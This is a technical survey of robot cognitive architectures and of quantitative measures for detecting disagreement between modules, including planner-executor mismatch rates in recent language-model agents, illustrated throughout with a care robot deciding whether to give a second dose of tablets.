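Silicon Coppelia has an affect module and, in its extended form, an ethics module. Johan Hoorn, Matthijs Pontier and Ghazanfar Siddiqui built it in Amsterdam by merging three earlier models of emotion. The agent rates the person it is dealing with on features such as goodness, beauty and usefulness, and uses these ratings to derive a level of involvement and a level of distance. The two levels are separate because someone can feel drawn to a person and wary of them at the same time.

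Pontier and Hoorn added moral reasoning in 2012. The agent rates an action a against principles of medical ethics, namely respect for autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm:

M(a) = Σ_g w_g b(a, g)

Here b(a, g) is how strongly the agent believes that the action furthers principle g, and w_g is the weight of that principle. The full decision rule then combines morality with affect. In outline, it is

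S(a) = w₁ M(a) + w₂ (1 − |p(a) − I|) + w₃ (1 − |n(a) − D|)

where p(a) and n(a) measure how kind and how harsh the action is towards the person, I is involvement and D is distance. The agent prefers an action that is about as kind as its involvement is high, and about as harsh as its distance is great. The figures below are invented, for a robot with an involvement of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1.

| Action | Moral rating | Kindness | Harshness | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
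|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the tablets | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Search the floor first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.675 | 0.650 |

The robot searches under the first set of weights and hands over what may be a double dose under the second. No module has a veto, as with the weighted votes in Rosenblatt's vehicles, so a strong enough feeling can outweigh a moral objection.

The designers let affect count to match human judgement. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. The combined system could reproduce this difference, which the moral module could not do alone. This supports the rule as a model of human judgement, but does not show that a care robot should share that judgement, since the reaction to the footbridge case may be either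 moral insight or squeamishness.

In another test, women went on simulated speed dates with an on-screen man and rated him much the same whether Silicon Coppelia or a hidden person controlled him. The conversations used prepared sentences, which are much easier to handle than free conversation, and not finding a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

### Ethics at the top

*Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives ethics the highest authority instead of assigning it a weight. The framework, usually shortened to ACE, has six layers, with orders passed down and reports passed up.

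| Layer | Job | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | Makes moral judgements | Missions and moral judgements |
| Global Strategy | Fits the mission to the surroundings | Strategic documents |
| Agent Model | Tracks the agent's abilities, limits and memories | The strategy, adjusted to what the agent can do |
| Executive Function | Plans tasks, resources and risks | A roadmap with tests for success |
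| Cognitive Control | Chooses tasks and switches between them | One task at a time |
| Task Prosecution | Carries out the task | Actions in the world |

The top layer uses a language model to interpret a constitution written in plain English. The constitution begins with three imperatives: to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding in the universe. A second part can draw on a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a third states the agent's particular mission. For Jeeves, an imagined household robot, the mission is to serve the family obediently. The imperatives outrank the mission, so Jeeves would politely decline an order that contradicted them and explain the conflict.

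If the user asks such a robot for her evening tablets, the Aspirational Layer might direct it to relieve her distress without risking a double dose. Global Strategy would add that the compartment is empty and that she denies having taken the tablets, and would set the aim of finding out whether she took them before giving her any more. The Agent Model would check the robot's memory of the evening and identify that the robot can search a floor and telephone a pharmacist. Executive Function would produce a roadmap with the search first and the call second. Cognitive Control would select the search, and Task Prosecution would carry it out, compare the result with the expected one and report success or failure.

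That report could be the weakest part of the design. If the robot searches the whole floor properly and finds nothing, the search task has succeeded, but the question about the dose is still open. A bare success signal would hide this from the upper layers, so the report has to include what the robot found.

ACE detects practical trouble with a function called frustration, which tracks the ratio of successes to failures and prompts a change of approach when failures mount up. This is about as close as ACE comes to an affect module. Shapiro and colleagues deliberately left out anything like the fight-or-flight response, which can take over a human brain from below, so that the agent would always follow its highest principles. Sloman's alarm allows that kind of takeover. ACE's design protects the ethics layer from panic, but the response to an emergency may have to wait for a decision from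 a higher layer.

It is unclear how fast that decision could arrive, because one passage lets the Aspirational Layer directly control any layer, while another sends its output only to Global Strategy. On the second reading, a moral objection would have to pass through four layers before it reached the one that moves the arm. Similarly, the top layer can in principle observe all the others, but it receives its information through Global Strategy, and lower layers pass up only what is significant. Cognitive Control, for instance, should report any moral dilemma it meets while choosing tasks, so it must first recognise the dilemma, although moral judgement is another layer's job.

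The three imperatives can also conflict. For example, telling the user that she has probably forgotten her dose would increase both her understanding and her distress. The imperatives have no fixed order of priority. Shapiro and colleagues recommend that several models judge together, which might expose a disagreement but does not provide a rule for resolving it.

They acknowledged that nobody had yet implemented the full framework. They proposed to test it with standard benchmarks, simulated attacks and user surveys, but the stories about Jeeves only illustrate the framework and don't test it. Some demonstration code followed, which its owner archived in August 2024. According to GWSzeto, a GitHub user who wrote up a reading of the code, each layer has two incoming and two outgoing message queues, with a control bus carrying messages down and a data bus carrying messages up. On receiving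 the mission, the top layer first generates its reasoning, then generates a message for each bus separately. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the report going up matches the order going down, so the two channels could themselves create a conflict.

### One memory for all the modules

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, organises his architecture around a shared knowledge base, which avoids some of the information loss that can occur each time a message passes through a layer. The knowledge base stores the agent's goals, abilities and current state, and the rules that apply to the agent. Three modules read and update it. The perception module describes the outside world. The reactive module predicts how the world may respond to the agent's actions, makes a plan and carries out its first step. The proactive module monitors the agent's condition, such as its battery,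 and chooses a goal when something needs attention.

The perception module checks new information against what the knowledge base holds about the physical world. A self-driving car, for example, checks whether a traffic light's position makes sense given its own, and raises a warning or discards the data if it does not. Of all these designs, this one comes closest to catching a conflict over facts before anyone acts on it. In the kitchen, the robot could use the rule that tablets do not vanish. If the compartment is empty and the user has not taken the dose, the tablets must be somewhere else, so the robot has a reason to look for them. Discarding the odd reading would be much worse, because that would remove the evidence of the conflict.

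Sifakis separates norms, which determine what the agent may or must do, from value systems, which rank the outcomes it prefers. The proactive module identifies the feasible goals, excludes those the norms forbid, and picks the most useful of the rest, so ethics acts as a veto. But Sifakis also says that breaking a norm may improve performance while incurring a sanction, and he leaves that trade-off to the value system. A designer has to decide which norms are absolute and which can be weighed against other outcomes, because a robot that treats a double dose as merely penalized will sometimes choose it. *CEAA*, an architecture for embodied characters in interactive software, weighs options without a veto. Its reasoning module compares competing desires by priority or utility and commits the agent to an intention (*CEAA*, 2026).

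The architecture has no affect module, but the proactive module serves some of the same functions. In one of Sifakis's examples, a factory robot delivers several packages to the wrong places, so other machines and the human supervisors stop trusting it. The robot detects the loss of trust and considers asking for a sensor check, making test deliveries or having a person verify its work. It responds because the loss of trust matters to its mission, whether or not it has anything like embarrassment.

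Sifakis argues that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge as well as on how it behaves. Two robots might both withhold the second dose, one because it recognised the risk and the other because it misheard the request. An observer would rate them equally, but the second robot would be dangerous whenever it heard the request correctly. A record of the knowledge behind each decision would distinguish them. Sifakis also holds that an agent with such cognitive properties would have to act intentionally, understand its norms and bear the consequences of its actions, and he thinks current AI systems do none of this. He puts the failure rate required for safety-critical work at about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,000 years of continuous operation, and considers this impossible to achieve with today's AI components. His architecture is a theoretical model and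 does not prescribe an implementation.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Modules | What passes between them | What notices a conflict | What decides | Built or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-CogAff | Perception and action at three levels, planning, self-monitoring, alarms | Motives and alarm signals | Self-monitoring; alarms notice urgency only | No fixed authority | Partly, in the MINDER1 simulation |
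| Critics and selectors | Critics at six levels in Minsky's scheme, three in EM-ONE | Symbolic descriptions; records of reasoning in Morgan's version | Critics | Selectors, or higher critics in EM-ONE | Simulated furniture and block building |
| Unified Mind Model | Perception, memory, planning, language, goals | Free text | Monitor | Thought Stream, within goals set by the Driver | MindOS, an engine for building agents |
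| Silicon Coppelia | Affect, ethics, choice of action | Numerical ratings | Nothing | Highest weighted total | Moral dilemmas, simulated speed dates |
| ACE | All five faculties in some form, spread over six layers | Orders down, reports up | Task failures at the bottom, moral review at the top | Aspirational Layer | Demonstration code, not the full framework |
| Sifakis's architecture | Perception, planning, self-maintenance, with norms and values as stored knowledge | Entries in a shared knowledge base | Consistency check in perception | Norms and value systems | Theoretical model |

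Of these designs, only ACE accommodates all five modules, and it has been only partly built. None of the designs has had a controlled test of all five modules together. Narrower projects focus on one part of the problem, such as affect in PsychoAgent, an ethics module that checks decisions in GRACE, or a separate monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner.

A proper test would give one robot the same set of conflicts with every module working, and then with each module switched off in turn. It would also compare the robot with a single language model given the same information and the same amount of computation. ACE and the Unified Mind Model both use language models for much of their reasoning, so if a robot built on either design handled the missing tablets well, the reason might be the language model rather than how the design divides the work.

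## How can disagreement between modules be measured?

Measuring disagreement between modules requires a way to count conflicts and to tell large ones from small ones. Modules can output strengths, probabilities, coordinates or sentences, and each kind of output needs its own measure. Each measure also requires the modules to share something, such as a list of possible actions or a unit of distance.

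### Competing actions

*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposes a measure of conflict between competing actions. It defines conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. To explain how people detect that a task calls for more concentration, the paper proposes that part of the brain monitors this conflict and that a rise in conflict triggers more control.

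They worked with neural network models in which every possible response has its own unit. A unit's activation rises with the support for its response, and units for incompatible responses inhibit each other through connections with negative weights. The measure is

C = −Σ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two response units, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over the pairs that inhibit each other. Suppose one unit in the tablet robot stands for going to the telephone, another stands for staying beside the user, and the weight between them is −1. With activations of 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, nearly three times as much, although the total activation is the same. If only one unit is active, the conflict is zero. (The original definition counts each pair in both orders, which doubles every figure.)

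The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier said that such a measure should increase with the strength and number of the competing responses, and should peak when they are equally strong. The formula meets all three requirements. For example, two units at 0.9 give 0.81, and three units at 0.5 give 0.75 because they form three pairs.

Botvinick and colleagues applied the formula to three existing models. One was a model of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and take longer if the word names a different colour. Those trials produced the most conflict in the model, and they also produce the most activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Botvinick and colleagues did not adjust any parameters, which makes this match more convincing, though the models did share some of the hypothesis's assumptions.

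The second model completes a word from its first letters. The letters FI activate FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE, so conflict is high even though any of them would be correct. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a free choice from a contradiction. Two equally good routes to the telephone would produce the same reading as a disagreement about whether to go there. Soar does make this distinction, with separate tie and conflict impasses.

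The reading also depends on when the monitor takes it. People who make a mistake in a fast task usually show a characteristic electrical signal over the front of the brain. The signal did not appear in an experiment where participants had to wait two seconds before responding. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the competition between responses was over by the time participants responded. Similarly, a robot's monitor has to read the modules' proposals before arbitration, because the command that reaches the wheels no longer contains the losing proposal.

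The formula needs activations on a common scale and a list of which actions exclude each other. Botvinick and colleagues describe two alternatives that need no such list, one of which is for modules that exchange vectors. The receiving module adds the incoming vectors, and their sum is short if they point in very different directions. Two vectors of length 1 add up to length 2 if they agree and to zero if they are opposite. Brooks's robot Allen stood still in front of a wall because its vectors cancelled in this way. But two weak vectors that agree also have a short sum, so a designer should divide the length of the sum by the sum of the vectors' individual lengths.

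The other alternative comes from Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from video camera images. On an ordinary road, the network's outputs formed a single smooth hump around the right direction. At a fork, both roads activated outputs, which changed this pattern. Pomerleau measured the difference between the actual pattern and the nearest ideal hump, and treated a large difference as a sign that the network needed outside guidance. This method works only if the designer knows what an output without conflict looks like.

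### Conflicting claims of fact

In the tablet case, suppose the perception module gives a probability of 0.8 that the user has taken her dose, and the language module gives 0.3, based on what she said. One way to measure the gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each module's probabilities with the average of both modules' probabilities.

Perception's probabilities for "taken" and "not taken" are P = (0.8, 0.2), the language module's are Q = (0.3, 0.7), and their average is M = (0.55, 0.45). The divergence of each from the average is

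D(P‖M) = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.198 bits

D(Q‖M) = 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.55) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.45) ≈ 0.184 bits

and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these, about 0.19 bits. To see what this number means, imagine that someone picks one of the two modules by tossing a coin, draws an answer at random from that module's probabilities, and shows only the answer. The divergence is the average amount of information the answer gives about which module it came from. It is zero if the modules have the same probabilities and 1 bit if they are certain of opposite answers.

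The modules have to assign probabilities to the same set of answers to the same question, and those probabilities have to be well calibrated, so that events rated at 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. Some part of the robot also has to convert statements such as "I haven't had them" into probabilities. The measure doesn't account for the stakes. If one module puts the risk of a dangerous drug interaction at 0.1% and another at 5%, the divergence is only about 0.02 bits, although the second estimate is fifty times as high.

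This measure can also count ignorance as disagreement. A module with no evidence about the dose might output a probability of 0.5, which differs from the perception module's 0.8 by about 0.07 bits. Dempster-Shafer theory avoids this by letting a module leave some of its belief uncommitted. Each module distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of answers, and any mass it puts on the set "taken or not taken" favours neither answer.

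The conflict mass K is the sum of the products of masses that the two modules put on incompatible answers. If both modules commit all their belief, then

K = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Here 0.8 × 0.7 pairs perception's "taken" with the language module's "not taken", and 0.2 × 0.3 is the reverse pairing. The two measures can give quite different readings:

| Perception: taken | Language module: taken | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Conflict mass |
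|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | No evidence | 0.07 (entered as 0.5) | 0 (all mass uncommitted) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The conflict mass handles ignorance better, but it can be high for two modules with identical outputs because it also counts uncertainty within each module. For example, a threshold of 0.4 would raise an alarm when both modules output 0.5.

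Dempster's rule for combining the modules' beliefs discards the conflicting mass and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1. In the tablet case, this leaves 0.24 for "taken" and 0.14 for "not taken", which become 0.63 and 0.37. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 that the rule can assign certainty to an answer that every source considers unlikely. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The only diagnosis they both allow is the tumour, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rest is conflict, so the rule discards it and scales the tumour's mass up to 1.

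The rule's result can be defended, because each doctor gave zero to the other's favourite diagnosis, and if both were completely reliable, a tumour would be the only possibility left. But conflict this severe is strong evidence that at least one of them is not reliable. If the program moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "any of the three" before combining, meningitis and concussion each end up with about 0.47 and the tumour with about 0.01. With or without this adjustment, a robot should report K along with the combined belief, because K is 0.9999 in Zadeh's case and the combined belief alone doesn't show that conflict.

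Dempster's rule also assumes that the modules have independent evidence. If two modules each assign 0.8 to the same hypothesis, the combined value is about 0.94. If both based their 0.8 on the same camera image, the robot's confidence rises without any new evidence.

### Predictions that fail

For predictions of quantities such as position, engineers use a test that compares the size of an error with the size they expected. If the prediction is ẑ and the measurement is z, the error is ν = z − ẑ. Its expected covariance, S, is a matrix that describes how large errors usually are in each direction and how far errors in different directions go together. It has to include both the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor. The test computes

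d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

which, if errors in different directions are unrelated, just means dividing each error by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

Suppose the planner predicts that the user will stay in her chair, but the camera locates her 0.6 metres to the side of the predicted position and 0.3 metres in front of it. If the standard deviations in those directions are 0.2 and 0.3 metres, d² is (0.6/0.2)² + (0.3/0.3)² = 10. When the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each dimension. In two dimensions, d² exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a value of 10 sets off an alarm. If the room is dark and the sideways standard deviation is 0.4 metres, the same movement gives a d² of 3.25, which is too low to set off the alarm. Gat's robot Alfred used a rough version of this test when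 it discarded sonar readings much longer than the last known distance.

The modules have to share a coordinate system and a clock. S also has to be realistic, because a module that overstates its uncertainty will pass almost any test and one that understates it will fail constantly. Slow drift is hard to detect because each error may stay below the threshold, but adding up several readings can help reveal it. Ten readings of 3.5 would each pass, but their total is 35, above the 5% threshold of 31.4 for ten independent readings in two dimensions.

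This test requires the outcome, which may come too late if the user is on her way to the medicine cupboard. A designer can instead compare two modules' predictions, using their difference as ν and the sum of their covariances as S. This again assumes independent errors. If both modules rely on the same faulty map, their errors partly cancel in the difference, so S is too large and the test misses real disagreements.

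### Contradictory beliefs and rules

Modules that store statements need a check for logical consistency. They usually enter their claims in a shared belief store, which a program searches for contradictions. Truth maintenance systems record which beliefs depend on which, so they can revise the right ones after finding a contradiction. Some can also keep several incompatible sets of assumptions at once.

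*The Observer–Situation Lattice* (Alqithami, 2026) adds a record of who holds each belief and in what situation. In one example, a maintenance robot in a building sees a wet floor, a remote supervisor sees only a general alert, and a security operator with other cameras sees nothing wrong. Each entry in the store consists of a statement, an observer paired with a situation, and a credibility weight between 0 and 1. Observers are partially ordered, with one ranking above another if it has at least as much information. Situations are similarly ordered, from general to specific. An observer inherits the claims of everyone below it, and a statement's credibility is the highest weight among the inherited entries.

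In the tablet case, the camera might enter "taken" with a weight of 0.8 and the user "not taken" with a weight of 0.7. Neither contradicts itself. The robot ranks above both because it receives both reports, so it inherits both statements and is the first place where the contradiction appears. The user's statement remains attributed to the user, which removes one source of false conflicts. The two weights add up to 1.5, so they do not form a probability distribution, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would not apply to them.

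Taking the highest weight means that ten independent witnesses with a weight of 0.6 count for no more than one. It also means that a new entry can raise a statement's credibility but never lower it. If the robot finds the tablets under the table, "not taken" becomes more credible, but "taken" stays at 0.8. The contradiction remains in the store until some process withdraws or revises an entry.

Comparing statements in pairs can also miss conflicts. Any two of the claims "the compartment is empty", "she did not take the tablets" and "if the compartment is empty, she took the tablets" can be true together, but all three cannot. A program may have to check many combinations to find such a conflict, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional yes-or-no statement. Thirty statements allow more than a billion. Alqithami uses a simple logic to keep the computation manageable, and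 notes that richer logics would require more computation.

Norms conflict when no available action satisfies all of them. Suppose a robot has the rules "give the evening dose by eight o'clock" and "do not give a dose until someone has confirmed that it is due". At half past seven it can obey both by calling a pharmacist, but at one minute to eight it probably can't, although neither rule has changed. Checking for conflicts between norms therefore requires some planning as well as comparing the rules' wording.

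Measuring disagreement also depends on a shared vocabulary. A rule against "giving a second dose" doesn't formally contradict a plan to "hand over the tablets" unless the store contains a rule linking the two. Without that linking rule, the system raises no alarm, and the log looks the same as if there had been no conflict.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if conflicts are rare. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps and its modules conflict in 2% of them, or 200. A detector that catches 90% of conflicts raises 180 correct alarms. If it also goes off in 5% of the 9,800 steps without a conflict, it raises 490 false alarms. Of the 670 alarms, 180, or about 27%, are correct.

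At one step per second, those 10,000 steps take less than three hours and produce a false alarm about every 20 seconds. A person supervising the robot would soon start to ignore the alarms. To make 90% of them real without missing more conflicts, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

Another option is to run a second check after every alarm. If the second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 87% of confirmed alarms are real, but the pair catches only 81% of conflicts. Independence is hard to achieve because the same bad lighting could cause errors in both detectors.

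The 2% is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often planners and executors disagree in some current robots. A designer needs this figure for the particular robot and task, because a detector tested on a set where half the cases are conflicts will seem much more reliable than it is in a kitchen. On such a test set, the same detector would be right in about 95% of its alarms.

The 90% also doesn't cover cases where two modules agree and are both wrong. If the language module gave too much weight to the camera's report, both modules might output 0.8 when the tablets are on the floor, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be zero.

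### Could one detector cover every kind of conflict?

A single conflict detector would be much simpler to build and maintain. In the brain, the best recent evidence suggests something between one general mechanism and a separate one for each task, although the anterior cingulate cortex becomes more active in many different conflict tasks, which might suggest a single detector.

Sabo, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing*, analysed scalp recordings of electrical activity from 507 people aged 20 to 70. Participants did three tasks. In one, they reported which of two bars had changed in brightness, and the conflict came from a change in the other bar's orientation. In the Simon task, a letter told them which hand to use, and on conflict trials the letter appeared on the side opposite that hand. The third was the Stroop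 task. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish conflict trials from the rest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The classifiers did better than chance within all three tasks. The researchers then tested whether a classifier trained on one task would work on another. An earlier version of the study, *Multiple Neural Modules Orchestrate Conflict Processing*, reported only chance-level results across tasks and concluded that the brain uses several conflict-specific modules. In the published version, the signal transferred in both directions between the brightness and Stroop tasks. It transferred weakly from the Simon task to the Stroop task but not back, and not at all between the Simon and brightness tasks.

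The failure to transfer is unlikely to be due to the equipment. Participants did the Simon and brightness tasks on the same day with the same recording system, and the Stroop task on another day with a different one, so transfer failed between the two tasks recorded under the most similar conditions. The same method could also be used to identify which hand people were responding with across all the pairs of tasks. The lack of transfer also fits people's behaviour, since those who had more trouble with conflict in one task had little or no more trouble in the others (the largest correlation was 0.13).

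There is also evidence for a shared mechanism. Sabo and colleagues cite work that found both shared and conflict-specific signals in the medial frontal cortex, the region that includes the anterior cingulate. In some experiments, dealing with conflict in one task helped people deal with conflict in the next. However, two attempts failed to replicate a well-known result of this kind, in which the benefit carried over from reading sentences to the Stroop task.

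The brain signal may not measure conflict. Clairis and Lopez-Persem (2023), in *Debates on the dorsomedial prefrontal/dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, report that researchers have linked the region to more than fifteen processes, including time perception, pain and physical effort. People also respond more slowly on conflict trials, and activity in the region increases with response time. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* (2024) warns that this confounds the usual comparison. To separate the two explanations, Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, scanned 24 adults during a conflict task and during a simple task with only one possible response, where slow responses cannot come from competition between responses. They found that brain activity fitted time on task better than conflict. Botvinick and colleagues had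 argued against this kind of explanation because the region also responds to errors, which tend to be fast.

Processing time is easy to measure and applies to every module, but it is an unreliable sign of disagreement. An alarm that goes off when a robot takes too long to decide would also go off for a blurred image or a slow network connection, and it would miss modules that quickly reach incompatible conclusions.

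This brain research doesn't settle what an engineer should build, but the measures give a separate reason to doubt that one detector would be enough. They take different inputs and their outputs have different units, so a conflict mass of 0.62 can't be compared with a d² of 10. Translating every module's output into one shared representation would help, but tasks that use the same representations are prone to interfere with each other, as Badre (2024) explains in *Cognitive Control*. For example, someone who talks while typing a text message may say a word they meant to type.

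A more practical design has a separate detector for each kind of conflict and one channel for all their alarms. The designer can put the detectors on a common scale by setting each threshold so that the detector goes off in, say, 1% of steps without a conflict. With five detectors whose errors are independent, at least one will still go off in about 4.9% of those steps, almost the false alarm rate in the calculation above. Botvinick and colleagues also point out that a single overall reading can indicate when more control is needed, but not where the conflict is. Each alarm should therefore include the two conflicting outputs, because a conflict about where the tablets are requires a different response from one about whether the robot may hand them over.

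## How often do planning modules disagree with the modules that see and act?

Many current robots and software agents divide their work between a slow planner and a fast executor. The planner is usually a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. It chooses subgoals, such as "stand to the left of the box", or waypoints (positions for the robot to reach). The executor turns these into actions. This design resembles Gat's three-layer robots, but trained networks replace most of the hand-written routines. The executor often receives the camera images too, so it can interpret the scene differently from the planner.

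### What passes between planner and executor

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed laboratory robot of this kind in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*. They adapted its software from π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that maps images and instructions to robot actions). The planner's language network has about two billion parameters, and the executor has 300 million.

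The planner takes in the images, the instruction and the current position of the arms, and produces up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint contains a target angle for each of the 14 joints, a command to open or close each gripper, and a duration. The executor converts a waypoint into at most 32 commands, which the arms carry out at 30 per second. The first waypoint takes about half a second. The robot then requests a new plan, because the scene changes too fast for the robot to finish the old one.

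The first version of the planner took 1,094 milliseconds per plan. With the executor's computation, each request took 1,266 milliseconds, so the arms moved only 29% of the time. The planner was slow because it generated each number in a plan with a separate pass through the network, which could take as many as 120 passes. Xie and colleagues changed the decoding method to generate a whole waypoint in each pass, so the longest plan needs only eight. Planning then took 125 milliseconds and the full request 293, and the arms moved 66% of the time.

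Faster planning also makes a plan less likely to conflict with the present situation. With the slow planner, the images behind a plan are almost 1.8 seconds old by the end of the movement, and a person walking at one metre per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time. With the fast planner, the images are about 0.8 seconds old. Comparing the planner with the executor might not reveal that a plan is out of date, because the executor on this robot relies on the same images, already processed by the planner.

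### How often the two disagree

In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planner and an executor interpret the same scene differently, which they call state mismatch. Both roles were filled by language models that can read images, and the tasks were computer puzzles. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box stuck against a wall. In MiniGrid, a player follows an instruction in a small grid that may contain keys, doors or lava. They tested 16 pairings of planner and executor, with eight attempts at each of 200 Sokoban and 150 MiniGrid levels.

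Each model had to give its subgoal or action and fill in a short form about the current screen. In Sokoban, the form had fields for the numbers of boxes, targets, and boxes on targets, and for the contents of the four cells around the player. In MiniGrid, it had fields for the numbers of visible keys, locked doors, closed doors, and open doors, and for the contents of the cell ahead. The planner and the executor filled in the form for the same screen without seeing each other's answers. A program compared the two forms and recorded a mismatch if any field differed.

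This method needs no answer key and no third model as judge. It works because both models use the same fields and permitted values, so it can't detect a disagreement about anything the form leaves out.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. Mismatch is the share of planner-to-executor handoffs in which the forms differed, and success is the share of attempts that completed the level. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are OpenAI's. Kimi K3 and Qwen3-VL-32B are open models from Chinese companies.

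| Planner | Executor | Mismatch, screenshots | Mismatch, text | Success, screenshots | Success, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 26.5 | 9.6 | 86.3 | 95.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.0 | 11.6 | 33.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.6 | 2.5 | 71.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.9 | 9.4 | 47.2 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 23.4 | 42.1 |
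| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2 | 89.8 | 8.7 | 20.8 |

When the same model was both planner and executor and worked with screenshots, Claude Opus 5 contradicted itself in more than a quarter of handoffs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about two fifths. A weaker executor made mismatches more common. The measure is strict, since a single wrong count makes a handoff a mismatch even if it doesn't affect the next move.

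### Where the disagreements come from

For the strongest models, most of the mismatch seems to come from poor perception. When Li and colleagues replaced the screenshots with text descriptions of the same screens, the mismatch rate fell from 26.5% to 9.6% for Claude Opus 5 and from 41.6% to 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol filled in the whole form correctly only about half the time from screenshots, in either role, but more than 98% of the time from text. With text, the mismatch rate hardly changed for Kimi K3 and rose slightly for Qwen3-VL-32B, so weaker models can misread written descriptions too.

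Some of the disagreement is random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. To measure this, Li and colleagues took 300 fixed observations and sampled eight answers from each model in each role. Two answers from Claude Opus 5 differed 25.8% of the time when both came from the planner role and 29.1% when both came from the executor role. Answers from different roles differed 50.3% of the time, about 23 percentage points above the average of those two figures. For GPT-5.6 Sol the excess was only about 8 points, so most of its disagreement between roles would also appear if one role answered twice. The excess must come from the roles' different inputs. For example, the planner saw older frames from the start of earlier subgoals, while the executor saw the most recent frames.

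Both models described the same current screen, so stale information did not contribute to these figures. The rate of disagreement could well be higher in a robot whose planner and executor use images from different moments.

A lossy interface can also prolong a disagreement. In the ordinary version of this design, the planner passes down a subgoal, and the executor passes back a status, such as "achieved" or "stuck". Neither message includes where the sender located the boxes. An executor that has misread the board therefore gets little help from the planner's better reading, and the planner may receive only a signal that something went wrong.

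Li and colleagues tested how extra information affects the executor. They paired 300 Sokoban screens with subgoals, some impossible, and added facts that Claude Opus 5 had produced about each screen. As executor, GPT-5.6 Sol handed impossible subgoals back to the planner 0.4% of the time without the facts and 94.5% of the time with them. A form filled with random values had no such effect. When the subgoal was possible, the facts raised the share of first moves that made progress from 69.9% to 94.5%. Random values also raised it, to 77.5%, so part of that gain may come from the format.

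This experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the interface from that of perception, because Claude Opus 5 reads the screens more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol does. To isolate the interface's effect, a designer would have to send the executor the planner's reading of the screens, including its mistakes.

Li and colleagues also supplied the true state of the board in complete Sokoban games. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Terra as executor, they report that mismatch fell from 61.9% to 7.3% and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. But the starting figures match those for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined, and elsewhere they report 75.1% success for this pair on Sokoban alone. The actual gain in success may therefore be closer to 9 points than to 37.

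### Obedience can hide a conflict

Checking whether the executor follows the plan can miss conflicts between them. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the executor's actions pursued each subgoal. Of the attempts in which the executor followed every subgoal, 82.9% still contained at least one mismatch.

That figure is a share of attempts, and an attempt can contain many handoffs. If mismatches occurred independently in 26.5% of handoffs, an attempt with six handoffs would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one. The result means that a check for obedience misses many conflicts, but it doesn't mean that obedient executors misread most screens.

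Comparing the planner's subgoal with the executor's status report can miss errors, because an executor can pursue the right subgoal based on the wrong facts. In one Sokoban example, the executor read a box as one column further right than it was. It pushed right twice instead of moving right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable. Similarly, a robot's executor could take tablets from the wrong compartment and report success, and neither the subgoal nor the status report would reveal the mistake.

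Ignoring subgoals can also be harmless. As executor, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 80.1% of its own subgoals when given screenshots and only 59.3% when given text descriptions, yet its success rate was higher with text (85.7%, compared with 71.8%). An executor that reads the board well can probably recover from some poor subgoals by ignoring them.

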